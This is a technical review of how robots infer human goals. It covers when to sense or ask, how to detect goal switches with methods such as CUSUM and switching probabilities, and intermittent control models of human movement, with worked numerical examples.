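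To test it, Tian and colleagues had a person use a joystick to steer a simulated robot arm towards one of four objects on a table. They recorded the gripper's position every 0.2 seconds and ran three algorithms on the recording. The first was the sensing-cost method. The other two measured at every step; one used the same filters, and the other was a Bayesian method with a noisily rational model. In the example they show, the sensing-cost method measured only between 1.2 and 4.2 seconds, at most 14 times. The other two methods barely changed their estimates in the first 1.2 seconds and had almost settled by 4.2 seconds, so the skipped measurements would have added little.

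For a larger comparison, they recorded an operator reaching for 20 randomly generated goals. They ran 40 trials for each number of candidate goals, drawing a new set of goals and a new true goal each time, and measured how long each algorithm took to give the true goal a probability of 90%. The times were similar, but the sensing-cost method took far fewer measurements. It also took far fewer with a simulated operator whose movements contained random errors. The human trials reused the same 20 recordings, so they provide less evidence about how people vary than the same number of separate recordings would.

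These results cover only how the robot updates its belief. The robot gave no help, and a recorded operator could not have reacted to it. The results are also given in number of measurements, not total computing time. Updating the filters took negligible time, but deciding when to measure took slightly longer than the Bayesian method's full update. Choosing when to measure therefore saves computation only if each measurement takes a lot of computation, for example to process a 3D image.

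### Why a confident robot stops looking

An observation can't remove more uncertainty than there is. When the robot gives the plate a probability of 0.99, only 0.056 nats of entropy remain. With w_h = 1 and a sensing cost above 0.056, a robot using the one-step rule rejects every possible observation, even one that would settle the question. Planning ahead raises the cost at which this happens but doesn't prevent it. Without new observations, the estimate's entropy never rises, so the robot never looks again. If the person puts the plate back and reaches for the mug, the robot will miss it.

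Tian and colleagues state openly that they assume a constant goal, and they give the formula that would relax this assumption. Before each time step, the robot would allow for the chance that the person has switched:

new P(goal j) = the sum over all goals i of P(goal i) × P(switching from i to j)

The i = j term covers the case where the person keeps the same goal. Suppose the person has a 2% chance of switching between the mug and the plate at every 0.2-second step, or about one switch every ten seconds. A robot that starts out 99% sure the goal is the plate, and doesn't look again, would be 97% sure after one step and 83% sure after ten. Under the one-step rule, with a sensing cost of 0.03 and the same 0.6-versus-0.3 observation as before, it would look again after 13 steps, or 2.6 seconds. If the chance of switching were 0.2% per step, it would wait about 25 seconds.

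No new evidence enters the calculation between looks, so the robot could work out the time of its next look in advance. The trigger is in effect a timer whose interval depends on how often the designer expects people to change their minds. If the designer underestimates that rate, the robot will check too rarely, and any method for detecting a goal change will receive its evidence late.

### Information that makes no difference

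Entropy also counts information that can't affect what the robot does. When the robot assigned the plate a probability of 0.9, looking had an expected information gain of 0.017 nats, but neither result would have changed its choice. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) argue that entropy alone can't measure how useful an observation is for a decision. They set a threshold on value instead. Similarly, Fang and colleagues' drone asked a question only when the answer could change its plan.

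Their agent compares the best plan that uses the next observation with the best plan that ignores it. It ignores the observation if doing so loses no more than a fraction κ of the value of the plan that uses it. At even odds in the kitchen example, watching first was worth 0.65 and acting at once was worth 0.5, so ignoring the observation would lose 23% of the value. With κ = 0.1, the robot would use the observation. If the probability of the plate were 0.9, ignoring the observation would lose nothing, so the robot would ignore it.

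Laouar and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss. If no reward is larger than R and each later step counts for less by a factor γ, the loss over d steps is at most:

κ × R ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − γ^d) ÷ (1 − γ)

This guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, it allows a loss of half the largest total reward the agent could have earned. In simulation, the planner still did better than its competitors on several standard problems because it spent less time on unhelpful observations and could look further ahead. It saved that time by considering fewer possible future observations while planning, so the tests don't show what happens when a robot turns off a real sensor.

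The value of repeated observations also depends on which goals the sensor confuses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) study robots that receive intermittent guesses about a user's goal, decoded from signals such as brain activity. They assume a fixed goal and independent guesses, and prove that the total loss from pursuing wrong goals stays bounded if every goal produces a different pattern of guesses. If two goals produce the same pattern, the loss keeps growing, however accurate the decoder is on average.

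In one simulation, five decoders each picked the right goal from four options half the time. The robot's cumulative extra distance from its target still ranged from 22.7 to 162.6, depending on how well the decoder separated the most similar pair of goals. An example with real brain recordings is less convincing. Two decoders tied at 35.1% accuracy on validation data, and one led to 9.6 times as much extra distance on new data, but their accuracy on the new data also differed (48.3% and 34.7%).

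### Choosing where to look

A mobile robot can choose where to observe from as well as when. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), a simulated observer moves around a grid, trying to work out which of three places another agent is heading for. It sees at most a five-by-five area in front of it. The researchers tested two grid sizes and three starting distances, with 50 tasks for each combination.

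The observer estimates the other agent's position and goal jointly, so it can learn from a view that doesn't show the agent, much as an estimator can learn when a sensor sends no reading. In every condition, this method settled on the right goal earlier than a method that was given the same sequence of views but ignored the empty ones.

Planning several moves ahead was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared a tree search over possible futures with a simple rule of walking towards the agent's most likely position. They counted a success if the true goal had a probability above 0.5 when the agent arrived. On the large grid with a starting distance of three cells, the search succeeded in 86% of tasks and the simple rule in 80%. At ten cells, the search succeeded in 30% and the simple rule in 60%. The search looked about four steps ahead on large grids, which was probably too few to reach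 a future in which it saw the agent. The simple rule had an advantage because its designers built in knowledge of the task. These tests also had no penalty for looking, so they are better evidence about where to look than about when looking is worthwhile.

### Bringing the informative moment forward

A robot that shares a task with a person can also influence what the person does next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, define a critical decision point as a state in which different goals call for different next actions. They score a state by adding up the disagreement between goals:

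M(state) = the sum over all pairs of goals of D(next actions under one goal, next actions under the other)

D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. On that measure, the early drift at the kitchen table scores 0.3 and the point where the paths diverge scores 0.8. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a threshold.

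Unlike expected information gain, M doesn't depend on the current goal estimate, so a goal the robot has almost ruled out counts as much as a likely one.

The robot simulates itself and the person taking turns, then takes the first step towards a future that both advances the task and gives the person a choice that reveals their goals. Anyone implementing this should check the signs, because the printed general algorithm adds M to a cost and minimises the total, which would steer the robot away from critical decision points.

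In the main test, a robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 dishes, which required 18.7 steps on average. Only the person knew which dish it was. The robot favoured steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, which left the person the steps that distinguish one recipe from another. On average, the robot's last wrong guess about the dish came around the middle of the task, earlier than with any other method.

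| Method | Average unnecessary steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using past actions | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without steering the person | 11.0 |

The rules of the task probably enlarged these differences, because neither partner could wait. A robot that didn't know the dish still had to act on every turn, whereas a real kitchen robot could stand still until it knew more. The comparison with information gain is also less clear-cut because, in the cooking task, the planner scored a future by how much it would change the goal probabilities, which is close to what an information-gain method does. The preference for widely shared steps mattered too. The robot guessed the dish well but wasted steps when it used only that preference, and it wasted fewer steps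 but guessed poorly when it used only the informativeness score.

Ghose and colleagues also ran two demonstrations with a real robot arm, with a researcher as the cook. Their method took one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other, while the other methods took between seven and ten. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot tried to drive a hider towards places where the hider's possible routes diverged. Over 30 real-world runs, with a researcher steering the hider, the robot needed 27 time steps on average to catch it. Searching at random took 39 more steps, and closing in on the hider took 24 more.

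The method assumes that people make no mistakes, never change their goal, and act only in ways the robot has stored for each goal. Steering people can also break the act-state independence that Good's theorem requires, because the robot's actions may influence the goal it is trying to infer. For example, someone who was undecided may settle on a parfait if the robot fetches the yogurt first.

A robot can instead wait for an informative observation and plan for it in advance. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) simulate a car approaching a pedestrian who may go left or right. The car estimates when the pedestrian's goal will become clear. It plans one path that suits either goal until then, and a separate path for each goal afterwards. If it expected never to find out, it would brake hard to be safe in either case. This method changes how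 the car plans, but not when it observes the pedestrian or updates its estimate.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot that can ask the person questions also needs a rule for when to ask them. Ong and Cortés, in *Event-Triggered Interactive Gradient Descent for Real-Time Multiobjective Optimization*, presented one in 2017 for questions about preferences. In their simulation, the robot has two objectives, to get close to each of two objects. The person can't write down a formula for how much each objective matters, but can say how they would trade one against the other at the robot's current position. The robot uses that answer to decide which way to move, and asks again when:

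distance moved since the last question = σ × (estimated slope) ÷ (L × J)

The slope is how quickly the robot is still improving things for the person, judging by their last answer. L limits how fast the person's answers can change as the robot moves, and J limits how fast the objectives can change. The designer chooses σ, between 0 and 1, to set how far the robot may move while relying on an old answer. When the slope is steep, a slightly outdated answer still points in roughly the right direction, so the robot can move further before asking again.

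Near the best position, the slope flattens and the robot must ask after shorter and shorter distances. But it also slows down, and Ong and Cortés prove that the time between questions never falls below a fixed minimum. By restricting σ, they extend this guarantee to a person who takes time to answer and needs a rest afterwards. If the person takes too long, no value of σ meets the restrictions, so the guarantee no longer applies.

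The rule limits how often the robot asks, but doesn't weigh each question against its benefit. Because the permitted distance shrinks with the slope, the robot can keep asking at a similar rate when there is almost nothing left to gain. The proof also assumes that the person's preferences don't change and have a single best compromise. The robot doesn't assign probabilities to goals, so the result is about learning preferences rather than updating a goal estimate.

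A minimum interval doesn't account for the full burden on the person either. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes an experiment in which a question and its answer took about five seconds and had little effect on how well participants did their own task. Yet in many of the conditions where the robot asked a question, participants found it less helpful and more distracting than when it didn't ask. The increase in distraction was statistically significant only when the robot asked from five metres away.

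An answer can also help with later tasks. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing a robot's questions across a series of tasks. The robot can ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference or help with a task. Teaching a skill may take more effort than doing the job once, but it can save effort if the same job comes up again. In simulated and physical experiments, the method significantly reduced the work left to the person, and the robot still completed its tasks. When the robot is unsure of the person's preferences, it plans only one step ahead in its beliefs to keep the computation manageable.

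## Detecting that the person has changed goal

People sometimes switch goals partway through a task. Someone reaching for a plate may notice it is dirty and decide to have coffee first. A robot that has already assigned a high probability to the plate being the goal then has to reverse its estimate, and plain Bayesian updating does this slowly.

Suppose the person has wanted the plate for so long that the odds are a million to one in favour of the plate. They then switch to the mug, and each action favours the mug by two to one. The odds for the plate fall to 500,000 to one, then 250,000 to one, and are about even after 20 actions.

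Even that is optimistic, because it assumes every action favours the mug. Suppose a person moves towards the mug's side with probability 0.6 if they want the mug and 0.3 if they want the plate. A person who wants the mug will make some other movement four times in ten, and each of those movements favours the plate by seven to four. The robot would need to observe about 72 actions on average.

The calculation is correct for a person who keeps one goal throughout, since many actions that suggest the plate should outweigh a few that suggest the mug. But the longer the person has kept the old goal, the longer the robot takes to notice a new one. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks*, describe this as premature convergence. In a job with several stages, the estimate can settle on a goal before the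 next stage begins.

### Allowing for a switch at every step

A robot that is already confident about a person's goal needs a way to reconsider it. Commonly, the robot allows for a small, fixed probability before each observation that the person has switched goals.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, write the adjustment for two alternatives. If L is the natural logarithm of the odds after the last observation and H is the switching probability, then just before the next observation:

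adjusted log odds = L + ln[(1 − H) ÷ H + e^(−L)] − ln[(1 − H) ÷ H + e^L]

When the odds are near even, this multiplies L by about 1 − 2H, so old evidence gradually fades. When L is large, the result levels off at ln[(1 − H) ÷ H], which limits the robot's confidence. At H = 0.5, the adjusted log odds are always zero, so only the latest observation counts.

With H = 0.01, the ceiling is 99:1. A robot that starts at a million to one therefore drops to 99:1 before the next observation, and the mug becomes the more likely goal after six actions that each favour it by two to one. With H = 0.1, the ceiling is 9:1 and three such actions are enough.

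With a higher H, the agent detects a change of goal sooner, but its estimate is less steady. Suppose every action favours one goal or the other by two to one, and a person who still wants the plate makes a mug-like action one time in three. With H = 0.1, two mug-like actions in a row put the mug ahead, even after a long run of plate-like actions. The chance that any two consecutive actions are both mug-like is one in nine. With H = 0.01, it takes six in a row, which has a chance of one in 729. Glaze and colleagues found that this trade-off becomes less severe as each observation provides stronger evidence.

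Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, tested the method with 12 novices who steered a robot arm by joystick. They set the switching probability to 0.1 per step. For each of four tasks, participants did one extra trial in which they changed goal partway through, and a button press recorded when. In these trials, a comparison method that assumed a single goal often gave a high probability to the wrong one. The better of two switching methods gave significantly more accurate probabilities.

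The switching probability may not explain all of that difference, because the better method also used the joystick commands, while the comparison method used only the arm's path. When participants kept the same goal, the comparison method was right slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

A ceiling on confidence also limits how much the robot helps. Jain and Argall's robot arm gave its maximum help only when the leading goal was more than 90 percentage points ahead of the next, which with two goals means odds above 19:1. At a switching probability of 0.1, the odds stay above 19:1 only if each new observation favours the leading goal by at least about three to one.

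With a fixed probability, a switch is also equally likely at every moment, whereas people probably switch more often after finishing a step than in the middle of one. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed probability with a small neural network that uses the history of observations to estimate the probability of each goal at each step. The network predicted unseen behaviour better than the alternatives in all the paper's tests. Those tests divided recorded behaviour into goals, so they don't show how well a robot could use the network while helping someone.

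### Hierarchical intention tracking

Huang and colleagues built a switching probability into a robot arm that helps a person assemble four pairs of wire connectors. The person aligns the pairs in any order, and the arm pushes each pair together. The arm has to estimate where the person is working and whether they want to be left alone or to take hold of the arm and redo a failed push.

The 2022 system updated its estimate of the person's target 30 times a second and its estimate of how they wanted to interact 5 times a second. Huang and colleagues made the slower estimate less sensitive so that the arm would not keep switching between avoiding the person and approaching them. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) extends the system. The extended version updates both estimates 30 times a second and assumes a 0.99 probability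 that the person keeps the same goal from one update to the next.

At 30 updates a second, a 0.99 probability of keeping the same target from one update to the next implies a 26% chance of at least one switch within a second, and one switch every 3.3 seconds on average. Participants spent almost three minutes on four pairs of connectors, so they probably changed targets much less often. The 0.99 makes more sense as a setting for how fast the system forgets old evidence. The implied switching rate also depends on the update rate, and at 5 updates a second it would be one switch every 20 seconds on average.

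To keep the arm steady despite this fast forgetting, the system waits before it acts on an estimate. It infers that the person is aligning a pair only if the probability of that location stays above 0.8 for two seconds, or 60 updates, so that it doesn't respond to a hand passing over one pair on its way to another. It infers that the person has finished when the probability drops below 0.25.

The arm waits for less time when the person seems to want to guide it. If the probability that they do stays above 0.9 for half a second, the arm starts moving towards their hand. This can be a mistake, because a hand on its way to a connector sometimes passes close to the gripper.

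The 2025 system therefore keeps checking while the arm approaches. If the probability that the hand is heading for a connector or the preparation area stays above 0.8 for more than a second, the arm backs off and returns to its own work. Once the person takes hold of the arm with more than 20 newtons of force, they control it, and the system stops tracking their goals until they let go.

Ten people tried the 2025 system with and without this self-correction, along with two simpler systems. They did six trials with each. Huang and colleagues excluded four trials in which participants didn't follow the procedure. The table gives averages per trial, except for the rating out of 5 of how well the robot understood the way the person wanted to interact.

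| System | Time (seconds) | Person's energy (joules) | Failed pairs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm works alongside the person, no guidance | 103.1 | – | 1.84 | – |
| Person guides the arm throughout | 64.5 | 31.8 | 0 | – |
| Tracking at both levels | 171.1 | 13.4 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Tracking at both levels, with self-correction | 167.1 | 8.9 | 0 | 4.7 |

The two tracking systems were the slowest. The arm moved slowly near people, and participants spent time redoing failed pushes. But people used much less energy with these systems than when they guided the arm throughout. The 2022 pilot, with five people, had a similar result, with energy falling from 21.0 joules to 5.7.

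Self-correction raised the rating for understanding by one point, a statistically significant increase. Among trials in which the arm wrongly approached the person at least once, average energy was lower with self-correction (9.3 joules compared with 20.5) and the time was shorter (178 seconds compared with 202), but the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain both differences.

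Participants rated the tracking systems less safe than the simpler ones. The tracking systems scored 3.4 without self-correction and 3.7 with it, while the simpler systems scored 4.1 and 4.3. One participant said they felt unsafe because the robot was trying both to avoid them and to cooperate with them.

The study is better evidence about when an arm should act than about the switching probability. Both tracking systems used the same probability of 0.99, and no version assumed a fixed goal, so the results don't show how much allowing for switches helped.

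### A separate test for change

A robot can also keep an ordinary goal estimate and run a separate test for a change of goal. The classic test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. After each action, the robot adds the action's log-likelihood ratio to a running sum, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and [old sum + ln(P(action | new goal) ÷ P(action | old goal))]

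The sum starts at zero, and the robot raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) describes how the sum tends to drift down and stay near zero before a change, then tends to climb afterward.

The test is fast because its sum can't fall below zero. Even if the actions before the switch favoured the plate by a million to one, the robot doesn't have to cancel that lead before it can detect the change.

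With the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a movement towards the mug's side adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Any other movement has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, so it subtracts about 0.56. If the sum starts at zero and the threshold is 3, the earliest possible alarm comes after five movements in a row towards the mug's side, which bring the sum to 3.47.

Most alarms take longer. For someone who wants the mug, the average contribution of an action is 0.6 × 0.693 − 0.4 × 0.560, or about 0.192. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actions under the new goal and under the old one. Dividing the threshold of 3 by this divergence gives an average delay of about 16 actions. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) gives the same relationship for tests with very few false alarms. The relationship is only approximate at a threshold this low, and a direct calculation for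 this example gives about 13 actions.

The delay in detecting a change of goal depends heavily on how differently the person acts under the two goals. If a movement had a probability of 0.9 under the mug goal and 0.1 under the plate goal, two such movements in a row would set off the alarm.

A false alarm is also possible, because someone who still wants the plate makes a mug-side movement three times in ten, and enough of these close together will take the sum to 3. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Gary Lorden's work, the statistician developed the first minimax theory of change detection in 1971. Such a theory looks for the test with the shortest worst-case delay among those that keep false alarms acceptably rare. Lorden measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and detection delay by its average in the worst case.

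In this example, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once every 160 actions. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to fewer than one every 1,000 actions, but it also raises the average delay from about 13 actions to about 24 and the minimum delay from five actions to eight. Each extra unit of threshold adds about five actions of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare.

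CUSUM is the optimal test if the robot knows how the person acts under both the old goal and the new one. In a kitchen, it would know this only roughly. If its model of someone reaching for a plate is poor, ordinary clumsiness can make the sum climb. The new goal could also be any of several objects, so the robot has to run a separate sum for each, and each extra sum can cause more false alarms.

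CUSUM doesn't need an estimate of how often people switch goals. If the designer has one, *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes a related test that uses it.

After an alarm, the robot needs a new estimate of the person's goal. A reasonable guess is that the person switched goals when the sum was last at zero. The robot can go back to its original odds and apply Bayes' rule only to the actions since then, leaving out the earlier evidence for the old goal.

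### When noise looks like a change of goal

A system with a short memory can respond quickly to a new goal without explicitly testing whether the goal has changed. *Robot Trajectron* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to predict where a robot's gripper is heading from its recent position, velocity and acceleration. The paper compares this network with a method that assumes the goal never changes and infers it from the gripper's distance from each object along its path.

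*Robot Trajectron* replayed ten recorded joystick-controlled movements to two methods. Each movement started towards one of four cubes and switched to another on the way. After the switch, *Robot Trajectron*'s own method picked the right cube more often than the other method.

The researchers then added random errors to the part of each recording before the switch, when the right answer was still the first cube. *Robot Trajectron* was still more accurate than the fixed-goal method with errors of up to 1 cm, but less accurate with errors of up to 2 cm, because it treated the noise as a change of goal.

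This is unsurprising given the size of the errors. In a separate test of shared control, Song and colleagues moved the gripper at 10 cm per second. At that speed it travels 5 mm in a twentieth of a second, so errors of up to 2 cm can easily hide its real direction. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the noise but delay the response to a real switch.

The experiment tested only the goal estimate, because the recorded operator received no help and could not react to the robot. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes the next version of the system, which models the user's behaviour instead of trying to predict a final target. Abrupt changes were still a problem. When the monkeys' target jumped, they had a lower success rate with help.

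### Declaring a switch when no goal fits

In a longer task, the robot also has to decide which of the person's earlier actions still matter. Someone who gives up on a smoothie and makes a parfait can still use the berries they fetched, but not the blender they switched on. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this in *I've Changed My Mind* and tested it in a cooking task with 30 recipes.

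The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a bank of action sequences that would achieve it. It keeps up to three candidate sequences, each a subset of the person's past actions that could all belong to the same recipe. When the person takes a new action, the robot adds it to every candidate and checks whether the result still fits a recipe. The order of the actions can vary.

The robot concludes that the person has switched goals only when no candidate fits any known goal. For example, if a person making a salad picks up chocolate, and no recipe contains both the chocolate and the earlier steps, the robot concludes that they have changed their mind.

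The robot then looks for past actions that could still be useful. It ranks them by how commonly they appear across the recipes and removes the least common first, until the remaining actions could all belong to one recipe. It then adds the latest action and keeps the result as a new candidate. It also clears the list of its own relevant actions.

To choose its next move, the robot looks three steps ahead from each candidate action. As with critical decision points, it prefers actions that many of the remaining recipes share. The switch rule changes which past actions the robot considers relevant, while a separate classifier estimates the probability that each recipe is the person's goal. The classifier, trained on 300,000 simulated action sequences, picked the right recipe for 86.8% of the sequences held back for testing.

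Ghose and colleagues paired each of the 30 recipes, as the first goal, with each of the other 29, as the second, which made 870 pairs. They ran three trials for each pair with three kinds of simulated cook. The first kind never changed goal. The second switched once at a random point and made no mistakes. The third also switched once, but had a 10% chance of making a mistake at every step. Without mistakes, a pair took 28.7 steps on average.

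The main comparison was with Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian filtering, adapted to cooking. When the cooks switched recipes, the new method identified the second recipe sooner, stopped guessing wrong earlier, was right for more of the task and wasted fewer steps. When the cook kept one goal, both methods made their last wrong guess around the midpoint. Two methods that assume a fixed goal, including an earlier version of critical decision points, did worse after a switch.

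We can't credit the switch rule alone for the new method's advantage over recursive Bayesian filtering, because the new method also selected which past actions to keep, used a trained classifier and steered the cook towards steps that would reveal the goal. The Bayesian version only watched the cook, and chose its own actions by comparing them with the cook's most recent one. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian inference isn't inherently limited to passive observation.

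Ghose and colleagues also ran a demonstration on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The researcher started a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait, repeating the same initial actions and the same switch with each method. The robot had fetched yogurt and a glass to help with the smoothie. When the researcher put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, the new method quickly detected the change, and the robot then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. Recursive Bayesian filtering identified the smoothie correctly but struggled to recognise the parfait until the last step. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right recipe was among the top three, which is a lenient standard for a robot that has to choose one action.

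### Why overlapping goals delay detection

The smoothie and the parfait both use berries, yogurt and a glass. If the person switches from the smoothie to the parfait and then fetches yogurt, all their actions still fit a smoothie, so the robot does not declare a switch until an action rules the smoothie out. This delay may do little harm, because help with a shared step is useful for either recipe.

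A delay in detecting a change of goal is more damaging when the old and new actions fit a third recipe. Suppose someone fetches berries for a smoothie, then decides to have plain oatmeal and fetches oats. If the robot has a recipe for oatmeal with berries, both actions fit it, so the robot doesn't detect the switch and may bring more fruit that the person doesn't want. This is more likely when the robot has more recipes, because more combinations of actions will fit one of them.

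The rule also ignores inconclusive evidence. An action with a probability of 0.6 under the new goal and 0.3 under the old one is possible under both, so such actions can never prove a switch, however often they occur. CUSUM would add up this evidence and eventually raise an alarm.

In other cases, the rule can infer a change of goal too quickly. It can't distinguish a change of goal from a single mistake that fits no recipe in the robot's bank, or from a sensible recipe that the bank lacks. With a threshold on accumulated evidence, the robot would tolerate an occasional odd action but take longer to respond to a real change.

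### How much evidence comes from real people

Much of the evidence on detecting a change of goal comes from simulated partners. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how detection affected safety when two simulated robot arms shared a workspace. One arm moved objects while the other helped, competed, got in the way or barely moved. The second arm changed its behaviour once, at a random point, in each of 1,200 episodes.

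Without detection, there were 2.34 collisions per episode after the goal changed, counting any time the grippers came within 10 cm of each other. Detection cut this to an average of 1.11 across methods. Within three time steps, or 150 milliseconds, the best unassisted method had caught 85.7% of the changes and the slowest 30.4%. All the methods had caught every change within five steps, and their collision counts ranged only from 0.99 to 1.29, so detecting a change a tenth of a second sooner made little difference to collisions in this task.

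Ghose and colleagues' comparisons across 870 goal pairs also used only simulated cooks, and their physical demonstration involved one researcher. The tests with real participants were small. Jain and Argall's 12 participants changed goal because the experimenters told them to, so they probably didn't hesitate as someone having second thoughts might. In the assembly studies, most goal changes happened when people finished one connector and moved on to the next.

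The 2025 assembly study includes an example of a person changing their mind unprompted. The person believed a push had failed and reached for the arm, which began to approach. They then saw that nothing was wrong and withdrew their hand, and the arm went back to its default position.

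## Intermittent control models of human movement

In 1947, the engineer Arnold Tustin published a recording of an operator turning a handle to aim a gun turret. The handle stayed still for much of the recording, with separate movements in between. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (Markkula, Boer and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the recording and reports a similar pattern in car steering. In its driving-simulator data, separate stepwise adjustments described steering better than continuous control did, both in ordinary lane-keeping and near the car's limits.

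Around the same time as Tustin, the psychologist Kenneth Craik studied people tracking a target by hand. He concluded that they work out a correction from what they can see, then complete it before using any new feedback. Balancing also shows signs of intermittent control. *State-space intermittent feedback stabilization of a dual balancing task* (Morasso, Cherif and Zenzeri, 2020) reports that the leg muscles that keep a standing person upright work in pulses.

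Theories of intermittent control, which are built on these observations, compete with theories of continuous control, in which feedback adjusts the movement at every moment. A smooth movement fits either kind of theory, because a hand has mass and moves smoothly even if its commands change abruptly. Álvarez Martín, Gollee and colleagues (2021), in *Intermittent control as a model of mouse movements*, note that it is notoriously hard to find where one correction ends and the next begins, and that some movements seem to have no separate parts.

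### A fast reach and its corrections

The earliest detailed models dealt with aimed reaching. Crossman and Goodeve treated a reach as a series of submovements, each lasting the same time and covering the same fraction of the remaining distance. If each one covers four-fifths, a hand 30 cm from a plate is 6 cm away after the first submovement, 1.2 cm after the second and 0.24 cm after the third. To land within 1.5 cm of the centre, the person needs two submovements. To land within 0.3 cm, they need only one more. In general, if each submovement leaves a fraction r of the distance:

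number of submovements = ln(2 × distance ÷ target width) ÷ ln(1 ÷ r)

Multiplying the number of submovements by the duration of one gives a version of Fitts' law, the well-established finding that the time to reach a target rises with the logarithm of the ratio of its distance to its width. But Crossman and Goodeve derived the same law from a continuous model, in which the hand's speed is always proportional to the remaining distance, so reaching times alone can't show whether people correct their movements intermittently.

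Meyer and colleagues explained why a fast first movement would often need a correction. Faster movements scatter more widely around their target, so speeding up a reach shortens it but makes it more likely to miss and need a correction, which takes extra time. In their model, people choose the speeds that minimise total time while still hitting the target on most attempts.

### Observer, predictor, hold and trigger

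These accounts apply to reaching for a stationary target. *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram, 2014) describes a more general model that also covers tracking and balancing. The model takes a standard continuous controller and restricts when feedback can change the command to the muscles.

The first part is an observer, which continuously estimates the position and speed of the hand. It runs an internal model of the arm and corrects the result using the senses:

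change in estimate = change the internal model predicts + L × (sensed position − estimated position)

A larger L makes the estimate respond faster to a bump on the arm, but also lets in more sensory noise.

The second part, a predictor, compensates for the delay between sensing and acting. It uses the internal model and the commands already on their way to the muscles to predict where the hand will be when a new command takes effect.

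The third part is the hold, which generates the movement between updates. It starts from the predictor's output and simulates how the hand would move under continuous control if the internal model were perfect. The hold then computes the muscle command from this simulated movement. The command keeps changing between updates, unlike in ordinary digital control, where a hold keeps it constant until the next sample. A single update can therefore be enough for the hand to speed up, slow down and stop at the plate. A held goal estimate, by contrast, stays the same until the next update.

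The fourth part, the trigger, compares the simulated movement with the observer's estimate and fires when a weighted sum of the squared differences passes a threshold. If only position counts, it fires when the two positions are far enough apart.

For example, suppose the threshold is 2 cm and the plate is 30 cm away. If the simulated hand has travelled 20 cm and the observer estimates that the real hand has travelled 19 cm, the prediction error is 1 cm and the trigger doesn't fire, even though the real hand still has 11 cm to go. If a bump knocks the real hand back to 17 cm, the error is 3 cm and the trigger fires. It also fires if the person picks a new target far enough from the old one, because the model measures both hands' positions relative to the target.

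The observer doesn't have to run all the time, since the hold uses its estimate only at an update. In simulations, Gawthrop and colleagues switched off the observer's sensory input after each sample. Doing this for 0.1 seconds had little effect, but doing it for 0.5 seconds made control poor.

### When a new update can begin

An update requires both a prediction error above the threshold and a minimum interval since the last update. The interval models the psychological refractory period, the finding that people respond more slowly to a second signal if it comes soon after the first. It also gives the controller time to compute the next movement.

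The remaining condition is that events close together count as one. After the trigger fires, the model waits for a short sampling delay before it reads the state of the hand and the target. If the target moves again during the delay, the model makes a single update based on their state when the delay ends.

Gawthrop and colleagues show how the last two conditions interact. They simulated a target that jumped away and came back after 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 seconds, with a minimum of 0.5 seconds between the model's updates. The model followed the target out and back when the jump lasted 1 or 0.5 seconds. In the two shorter jumps, the target returned before the model could update again, so the response lasted 0.5 seconds in both cases.

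These jumps were instantaneous. When the researchers smoothed them slightly, the trigger fired before the target had finished moving, and the first response was too small. A sampling delay of 0.1 seconds fixed this for the three longer jumps. In the shortest jump, however, the target was already moving back by the end of the delay, so the response was smaller than the jump. The psychologist Margaret Vince observed the same effect in people in 1948.

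### How an event trigger can look like a clock

With a threshold of zero, the model is clock-driven and updates every time the minimum interval ends. Gawthrop and colleagues compared this with an event-driven version that had the same minimum interval of 0.5 seconds. When the target moved at 1.1 seconds, the event-driven controller responded at once and needed no further correction, while the clock-driven one did not respond until its next update at 1.5 seconds. An unexpected constant push later set off several updates in the event-driven version, until the observer had correctly estimated its strength.

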